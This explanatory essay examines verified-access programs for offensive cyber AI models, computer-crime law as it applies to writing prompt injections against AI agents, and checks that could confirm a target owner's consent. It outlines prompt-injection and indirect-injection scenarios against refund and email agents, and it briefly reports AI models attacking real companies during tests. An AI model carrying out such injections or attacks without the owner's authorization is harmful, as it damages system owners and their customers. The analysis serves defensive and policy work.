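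Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organization's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may carry out authorized attack simulations, take software apart to study it, and analyze malware. They can give access only to their internal security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not resell it. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google doesn't describe a way for individuals to join.

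### Attacks on other companies' AI agents

The three programs' rules don't mention writing prompt injections or jailbreaks against another company's AI system, so a tester can't tell whether such work counts as ordinary red teaming or needs a higher tier. The general authorization requirement presumably applies, since an AI agent is a computer system. But when one company runs the agent and another supplies the model, a tester might not know which of them must authorize the work.

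A more basic problem is that the client in the airline case may not need the special access these programs offer. The programs loosen safeguards against hacking, and those safeguards may not block a request for twenty customer messages. If an ordinary model writes the messages, the client has no reason to apply, and nobody will check him.

### Three separate facts

A check on a requester could establish who they are, what they do for a living, and whether the target's owner has agreed to the test. Confirming one of these facts mostly doesn't confirm the others. Someone whose identity has been verified can still lie about being a security tester, and an actual tester can attack a company that never hired them.

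| Program | Identity | Profession | The target owner's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individuals | Verified | May have to describe their work | User's promise |
| Daybreak, organizations | Verified | Reviewed, but OpenAI doesn't say what proof it needs | Customer's promise |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Verified | Applicant's description | No proof listed |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Verified | Documents required | In-house and government teams confirm it, without listed proof |
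| Anthropic Specialized Access | Verified | Reviewed in depth | Authority shown for a type of system, not for each target |
| Google Fairwind | Background check on the organization | Covered by the same check | Required, but no proof listed |

OpenAI said in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that wider access would require more confidence not only in who is using a model, but also in which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized.

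In the same announcement, OpenAI described asking two versions of GPT-5.5 to try an exploit on a live website. The request gave a made-up address and didn't mention permission. The version for ordinary verified defenders declined and offered a safer check. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, wrote a program to attack the site and tried it on a local practice system. OpenAI intended this model for customers who had passed stronger checks, so the example isn't a security failure. But those checks concerned the customer, and nothing in the request showed that the website's owner had agreed to the test.

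OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a newer model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set." This training should help prevent accidents like those in which Claude models attacked real companies during tests, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest researcher from including someone else's system in the scope.

An honest professional can also pass all these checks on behalf of a dishonest client. Suppose the freelancer had verified access and used it to write the eight messages. The developer would know her name and might have good evidence of her skills, but it would know nothing about the man who hired her. She would sincerely tell the model that the work was authorized, because he had told her so.

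A security firm that wants to use its access to Anthropic's models for customers needs separate approval for each service it offers. Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, but the listed requirements don't include evidence that each customer owns the system it wants tested.

Developers could also require proof that the customer controls the target domain, as some automated testing tools already do. That would make it harder for a verified customer to direct an AI agent at a stranger's website, though it wouldn't catch someone practicing on a copy of that site.

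### The case for verified access

Defenders need some of the same tools as attackers, but ordinary models often refuse to provide them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates, the same problem that led Hugging Face to switch models during an attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that most AI developers have wrongly avoided offensive work altogether, although security teams have long attacked their own systems to find weaknesses before attackers do.

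OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, one of the restricted models, to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google, which fixed them. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't solved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its own announcement, so the Chrome fix is better evidence. The fix shows that a permissive model can help defenders, but it doesn't show that the checks keep attackers out.

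Verified access should also make abuse easier to trace. A developer that has checked a customer's identity and kept records of their requests can give investigators a name, whereas an attacker with an ordinary account may have registered under a false one. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data for this reason, but organizations that already have an exemption for certain models can use the program without data retention. In April OpenAI warned that it may see less of what customers do when they reach its models through another company's platform.

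Tracing works best when someone reports a crime and investigators know which developer to ask. In the airline case, the developer might have the messages on record but not know about the fraud, and the airline wouldn't know to ask for them.

### Stolen accounts and open models

Identity checks are less useful if a criminal can use someone else's account. OpenAI's physical keys make it much harder to get in with a stolen password, but they can't stop an authorized employee from letting someone else use the account. Brute Ratel's developer blamed a leaked license on a customer's disgruntled employee. Businesses may also connect their software to a model with an API key, which works like a password and which a thief can copy. Anthropic limits these keys to seven days in its Defense tier and will stop allowing them on December 15.

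OpenAI says in its application form that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. It has also admitted that its verification process had a technical fault, and it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It hasn't explained the fault, but the removals suggest that some people had gained access without a proper check. OpenAI didn't report any abuse by these people, and the three companies' program pages don't describe any by verified users, though a company would be unlikely to announce abuse there.

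Open-weight models are a bigger limitation, because criminals can use them without identity checks or monitoring by the developer. OpenAI expected this from the start, predicting in February that many models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Flynn argues that smaller open-weight models may struggle with complicated repairs and require teams to build their own tools. That may well be true, but criminals don't need to repair anything, and Google is promoting a competing product.

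Restricting the best models is therefore more likely to delay attackers than to stop them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen systems before powerful attack tools become common. A delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts this but objects that large companies get most of the benefit, while the independent maintainers of open-source software face the attacks that follow.

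### Who gets left out

O'Shei's objection is fair for GPT-6 Cyber, which individuals can't apply to use, but weaker for the lower tiers. Anthropic invites open-source maintainers, bug bounty hunters and independent researchers to apply for Defense Access, and OpenAI said in April that it had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects with free security scanning.

An honest researcher could also be turned down because of where they work. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In October, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to another use or compel the applicant to give access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are reasonable, since a government might force a local company to hand over its account.

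The freelancer would have trouble getting offensive access even if a real airline had hired her. As an individual, she could apply only for Blue or Defense Access. If she set up a testing company, it could apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. But unless the company had an accreditation or another recognized credential, Anthropic would expect it to be at least a year old and to have two certified testers. A signed letter from the airline wouldn't make up for the lack of a second tester. She could still do the job with an open-weight model on her own computer, and no AI developer would have a record of it.

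## What does the law expect of someone asked for an attack, and what can they check?

The law usually treats someone who honestly believed they were helping with an authorized test very differently from someone who knew they weren't. The main computer-crime laws in the United States and Britain depend on what a person knew or intended as well as what they did. They don't require a freelancer to investigate her client, but a few checks can keep her from helping a thief, and a record of them would help show she acted honestly. These laws predate companies' use of AI agents, so it is uncertain how far they cover text written to hijack one.

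### Entering a system without permission

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Its first offense applies to a person who "knowingly accessed a computer without authorization", or exceeded the access they had, and so obtained government secrets. Other offenses cover obtaining ordinary information, committing fraud and damaging computers. In Britain, section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorized access a crime only if the person knows at the time that it is unauthorized.

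If the chat window in the airline example led to the airline's live agent, the freelancer sent attacks to a stranger's computer. Under the British wording, she would have a defense if she honestly believed that the client's company owned the agent. But her ignorance might not protect her if she had guessed the truth and chosen not to ask. Under a rule called willful blindness, American courts can treat a person as knowing something if they believed it was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. The rule doesn't cover a freelancer who never suspected anything, even if she was naive.

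The client has no honest belief to rely on, but it is still unclear whether sending the messages would make him guilty of unauthorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. The client's lawyer could similarly argue that any customer may send the agent a message, since the airline invites the public to chat with it. A prosecutor could answer that customers may chat with the agent but not operate its refund tool, and that the messages were a way of operating it.

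The outcome might depend on how the airline built its system. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*, the US Justice Department has stressed technical barriers, as well as contractual limits, when deciding whether someone exceeded their access. If the airline's payment software blocks large refunds and an attacker gets around the block, the case looks like ordinary hacking. But if the only limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, a court would have to decide whether that sentence is a barrier or just a rule that the agent failed to follow.

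The law applies more easily to an indirect injection that steals private data. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and the recipient's AI assistant follows them and sends the attacker private files. The attacker has obtained information they had no permission to see, but they never logged in to the victim's account, so a court would still have to accept that making the assistant fetch the files counts as access. An injection that makes an agent delete files might instead fall under the offense of deliberately damaging a computer.

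For improper refunds, a prosecutor might prefer to charge fraud. US wire fraud law covers schemes that use electronic communications to get money by deception, so the case wouldn't depend on whether the client had permission to use the agent. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 explicitly covers false statements made to a machine.

### Supplying the means

The freelancer may never touch the airline's system, but Britain also has an offense for people who supply the means of an attack. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, under the heading *Computer misuse offences*, covers anyone who does one of the following:

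- makes, adapts, supplies or offers an "article", intending that someone use it to commit a computer crime
- supplies or offers an article, believing that someone is likely to use it that way
- obtains an article in order to commit such a crime, or to pass it on for that purpose

The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The term "article" includes "any program or data held in electronic form", so a document containing eight attack messages would very probably be one.

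Under these rules, the freelancer commits a crime by writing the messages only if she intends someone to misuse them. Sending them to the client is a crime even if she only believes he is likely to misuse them. If he has completely fooled her, she has neither that intention nor that belief. If she has guessed that he has no connection with the airline, she could be guilty when she sends them, even if she would rather he didn't use them. If she has only vague doubts, a jury would have to decide whether they amount to a belief.

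The client could commit an offense by obtaining the messages, before he tried any of them. However, section 3A covers only articles for use in the act's main offenses, which are unauthorized access and unauthorized acts that impair a computer or risk serious damage. If persuading an agent to pay a refund isn't one of these, section 3A doesn't apply. The Fraud Act might, because it has a separate offense of supplying articles for use in fraud.

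The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, commits member countries to pass laws of this kind. Article 6, in the edition published by the Council of Europe (2025), covers making or distributing devices, including computer programs, designed or adapted mainly for computer crime. It also covers passwords, access codes and similar data. The person must act intentionally and without right, and the article excludes tools for authorized testing.

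It is less clear whether this wording covers a prompt injection. A paragraph of English isn't a device in the everyday sense, and it counts as a program only if we accept that a model runs it as a computer runs code. It also doesn't seem similar enough to a password. But the Council of Europe notes that the convention "uses technology-neutral language" so that countries can apply its offenses to future technologies. The freelancer would be subject to national law rather than the treaty, and the British law covers text more easily because it includes data.

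The US anti-hacking act covers trafficking in passwords but has no general offense of supplying attack tools. Prosecutors can charge a supplier with conspiracy, or with aiding and abetting someone else's crime, and both depend on the supplier's knowledge and intent. They can't charge an AI model, because it isn't a legal person. If the client had used a model to write his messages, prosecutors would look at him first. The legal position of the model's developer would depend partly on what its staff knew, and the company would presumably point out that he had agreed to its terms of use.

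### The "stress test" sellers

Some sellers of attacks have tried relying on their customers' promises. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or network with traffic until it stops working. Companies have an honest reason to buy a controlled flood, because it shows them how much traffic their own systems can take. Websites called "stressers" or "booters" sold floods to the public, supposedly for this purpose, for a few dollars to several hundred dollars a month.

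In December 2022, US prosecutors charged six men with running such sites. All six sites made customers agree to test only their own networks, according to Krebs on Security (2022). IPStresser, which had more than two million registered users, also asked for a digital signature. Its alleged operator, John Dobbs, said in 2015 that these terms protected him legally. In emails quoted by Krebs on Security (2023), he argued that only the user was liable for an unauthorized test.

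FBI agents posed as customers and bought attacks. One of them stated in an affidavit that none of the sites asked for proof that the FBI owned the computer it wanted to attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Prosecutors in Los Angeles and Alaska Charge 6 Defendants* reports that the FBI considered the testing claims "a pretense". The affidavit also cited thousands of messages that, in the agent's view, showed that both the operators and their customers knew the targets belonged to other people. The department used the same language when it later seized nine more web pages.

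These are prosecutors' allegations, and Dobbs pleaded not guilty. The trial of Matthew Gatrel provides firmer evidence. Krebs on Security describes it as the first proper test in court of the claim that running a booter is a crime. DownThem, one of Gatrel's two sites, had launched more than 200,000 attacks on targets including schools, banks and people's homes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man Convicted of Federal Criminal Charges*, he advised customers on disabling particular kinds of computer. He would also attack a prospective customer's intended victim and send a screenshot to prove that the service worked.

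A jury convicted Gatrel on all three counts in September 2021, and he received two years in prison. Juan Martinez, a customer who became one of DownThem's administrators, pleaded guilty and got five years' probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Gatrel's case shows that a seller can be guilty if he knows what his customers are doing and helps them do it, but not that every seller who fails to check who owns the target is guilty. Allison Nixon, a researcher who has followed the trade for years, told Krebs on Security that there is no legal way to run such a service without verifying ownership, whatever the terms of service say. Her opinion isn't a legal ruling, but checking ownership is sensible for anyone whose own machines carry out the attack.

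The sites also multiplied their traffic by bouncing it off misconfigured servers belonging to strangers. Even a customer who owned the target could have agreed only to the flood, not to the use of those servers.

The freelancer is in a better legal position than Gatrel, because she supplies only text and hasn't helped anyone attack a victim she knew about. She could have the client promise in the contract that he owns the agent. Judging by the stress-test cases, that promise would give her little protection if her emails showed she knew he didn't.

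By April 2026, prosecutors in Anchorage and Los Angeles had charged more than 11 people in four years, and the authorities had seized over 100 domains. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* reports that services that sell attacks have continued to spread. Two of the sites seized that month claimed to launch tens of thousands of attacks a day.

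### The 2022 policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Under the definition in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, which HackerOne also uses, the researcher must aim to improve security without harming anyone.

The definition doesn't require the owner's permission. That helps the passenger in the airline example who tries a message on the booking agent, keeps no refund and reports the problem. The department also said that breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for a federal charge, so a researcher shouldn't face one just because a chatbot's terms forbid testing.

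According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), prosecutors have to consider both what a person did and what they intended. Calling the work research isn't enough. The Justice Department gives the example of someone who looks for flaws in order to extort a device's owner. The client who wants improper refunds couldn't claim to be doing research either, because of that intent. The freelancer would have a reasonable case if she expected the airline to use her messages to repair its agent.

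The policy offers limited protection because it guides federal prosecutors but doesn't change the law. It doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors, and according to Mondaq, it has no effect on civil claims, so a company can still sue.

The definition may also leave out some AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The definition concerns security flaws. A prompt injection that makes an agent leak customer records is plainly a security flaw, but a researcher who shows that an agent gives dangerous medical advice may not be studying security.

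### Permission from the wrong party

Two security testers in Iowa were jailed in 2019 even though they had a real client and a signed letter. The state's court administration had hired their firm, Coalfire, to test its computer systems and buildings. Shortly after midnight on September 11, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn entered the Dallas County Courthouse, set off an alarm and waited for the police.

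In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the two men recall that six officers verified their authorization and told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them jailed. Leonard insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorize such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* reports that county officials also argued that the authorization letter was invalid because the county owned the building. The sheriff sought a burglary charge that carried up to five years in prison.

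The state courts commissioned an independent investigation, which found no deception or ill intent by Coalfire or the court administrators. The Associated Press (2019) reports that the investigation also found the contracts ambiguous about whether testers could enter after business hours. It found that the state probably had authority over the security of its own areas inside county courthouses, such as the courtrooms and judges' chambers, but that it was unclear whether this extended to the rest of the building. KGLO adds that no lawyer for the courts had reviewed the agreement. The testers maintain that their client specifically asked for covert entry after hours.

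The county attorney dismissed the remaining trespass charges in January 2020, according to Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020). The two men sued, and on January 21, 2026 they settled for $600,000. Their lawyer calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts in Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. The settlement doesn't establish who had the right to permit the break-in, although the testers say it confirms that their work was authorized. It suggests that the county preferred paying to going to trial.

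This case involved burglary charges and a physical building, but a test of an AI agent could go wrong in the same way. A manager at the airline might order a test of a booking agent that an outside vendor runs. The freelancer could phone the manager and confirm that the job was genuine, as the officers in Iowa did, but she still wouldn't have the vendor's permission. She should also ask who owns and runs each system the test will touch, and whether they have agreed to it. An honest belief that she had permission might protect her from conviction, but DeMercurio and Wynn's experience suggests that it wouldn't necessarily prevent an arrest or years of litigation.

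Iowa's chief justice responded by requiring that a lawyer review future contracts and that court officials consult sheriffs, which addressed the confusion directly. He also banned physical break-ins and visits outside business hours. Those bans seem excessive, since burglaries also happen outside business hours and the testers say they found the courthouse door unlocked late at night.

### What a safe harbor can promise

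An owner can avoid some of this uncertainty by publishing its permission in advance. Under the AI research safe harbor that HackerOne (2026) introduced in January, an organization promises not to take legal action over good-faith research on its AI. It also waives some restrictions in its terms of service and agrees to support researchers if an outsider brings a claim against them. These promises cover only AI systems the organization owns or controls.

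HackerOne already had a safe harbor for ordinary software, which new programs get by default. Once an organization opts in to the AI version, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. HackerOne also says that an organization shouldn't withdraw protection from research already covered, or decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. GitHub reserves that decision for itself, so researchers testing GitHub have more reason to ask before trying anything unusual.

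A system's owner can permit access to its own computers and agree not to sue, but it can't waive another company's right to object. GitHub warns researchers that it "cannot bind any third party" and tells them to contact an outside company before testing that company's services. If a report affects another company, GitHub won't pass on the findings until that company promises in writing not to take legal action against the researcher.

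An AI agent can involve several such companies. The airline may write the agent's instructions, while a vendor hosts the agent, a developer supplies the model and a payment company sends the refunds. If the airline adopted HackerOne's safe harbor, it could permit tests of its own refund rules, but not a test that exposed other companies' records on the vendor's servers. The airline might help the researcher respond to a claim from the vendor, but that help is less valuable than the vendor's permission.

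### What an attack-maker can check

The freelancer could take several precautions that require no legal training. The most useful is to contact the airline using details she finds herself. Many companies list a security contact in a public file on their website called security.txt, and she could also call the main switchboard and ask for the security team. Without describing the attack, she could give her client's name and ask whether the airline has hired him to test its booking agent.

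An honest client may want the test kept quiet, so the person asked to run it should tell him before she confirms it with the company. Even in a covert test, someone senior at the company knows about it, and the client can tell her whom to ask for. She should still find that person's number independently. If the client objects to any contact with the company, she has good reason to turn down the job.

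An AI model usually can't phone a system's owner to confirm permission for a test, but the model's developer could add a step in which the owner confirms by email from the owner's own domain. Without that step, the model can treat permission as unknown and offer help that would be reasonable whether or not the owner has agreed.

The freelancer can also ask who will receive the results. The client can lie, but she can insist on sending the report to the airline's security team herself. An honest consultant might dislike this, since consultants prefer to present their own findings, but the two of them could agree to send it together.

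She could also describe the weakness without supplying a working attack. She could report that the agent grants refunds based on what customers say about their bookings, and recommend that the payment software check the booking record and enforce the limit. The airline's engineers could make that repair without seeing any of the eight messages. But owners sometimes dismiss a flaw until they see it exploited, and OpenAI's bounty for its own agents requires a working attack. Anthropic's disclosure policy takes a middle course. According to CyberScoop, it limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. The freelancer could demonstrate one message to the airline on a call and keep the rest until it asked for them.

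If she does write working messages, she can limit them to a test copy, which keeps her off a stranger's live system and removes most of her own risk of an unauthorized-access charge. She could build the copy herself around an invented airline, with its own fare names and a fake payment tool, so that a thief would have to adapt the messages before using them. That is a modest obstacle, because some contest attacks needed only small edits to work in many settings.

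Finally, she can tell the affected developer. If the messages exploit a weakness in the model, its developer needs to know about it regardless of who the client is, and the vendor that runs the agent may need to know too. She should settle whether she can report it before accepting the job, because a confidentiality clause could prevent her from doing so later. The client's wishes may also conflict with the developer's rules. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers not to tell third parties or the public about a flaw in its systems until the company notifies them that they may.

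How well these checks would have worked depends on whether the client sent her to the airline's live agent or to a private copy under an invented name.

| Check | The airline's live agent | A copy under an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Contact the owner independently | Probably exposes the client, if she reaches someone who would know | Fails unless something in the copy leads her to the airline |
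| Ask who will receive the messages | Fails if he lies | Fails if he lies |
| Send them only to the owner's security team | Keeps them from him | Fails, because he controls the invented company's address |
| Describe the weakness and withhold the messages | He gets a useful hint but has to write his own attack | The same |
| Attack only a test copy | Protects the airline during the work, but he still gets the messages | Fails, because he supplied the copy for this purpose |
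| Tell the affected developer | The airline can repair its agent if she reports before he acts | The model's developer may learn of the weakness, but the airline may not |

When the client hides the real target, withholding the messages is the only one of these checks that reliably keeps him from getting a finished attack. If the freelancer can't confirm the owner through anyone but the client, she should therefore sell him only a description of the weakness and advice on fixing it. An honest small business would still get most of what it needs. A model could answer the same request the same way, and neither would have to accuse the client of lying.

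### Researchers with no permission to show

These checks would be hard on independent researchers, who often test a company's AI because the company hasn't asked anyone to. If everyone asked for an attack insisted on the owner's consent, a company could block embarrassing research by not answering requests. This objection is serious because, according to Stanford HAI, AI companies often block safety research through their terms of service or suspend researchers who report flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor.

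A researcher who writes and tests their own attacks has no client to check and knows what they intend to do with the results. When they ask a contractor or an AI model for help, they become the requester, whom the contractor or model may need to check. Most of that help shouldn't require anyone's permission, such as explaining how prompt injection works, designing an experiment, analyzing results or testing an agent that the researcher built on an open-weight model. It makes sense to reserve strict checks for working attacks on a particular company's agent, especially one that can move money or read private records.

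If the company has published a safe harbor or bug bounty policy, the attack-maker can read it on the company's own website instead of relying on the researcher's word. The policy shows that the company permits some testing, but not that this researcher will follow the rules. The attacker who broke into Mexican government systems claimed to be working on a bug bounty. The attack-maker can reduce the risk of misuse by agreeing to help only if the results go straight to the company's program.

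Some worthwhile research would still be delayed or lost. Suppose a journalist suspects that an airline's agent reveals passengers' travel plans, and the airline has no disclosure policy and doesn't answer her. A cautious freelancer or model would refuse to write the attack, and passengers might learn of the leak later or not at all. The journalist could test the agent herself. If her work met the Justice Department's definition, federal prosecutors shouldn't charge her, but the airline could still sue. More safe harbors would help, because the freelancer or model could then rely on the airline's published permission instead of deciding whether to believe the journalist.
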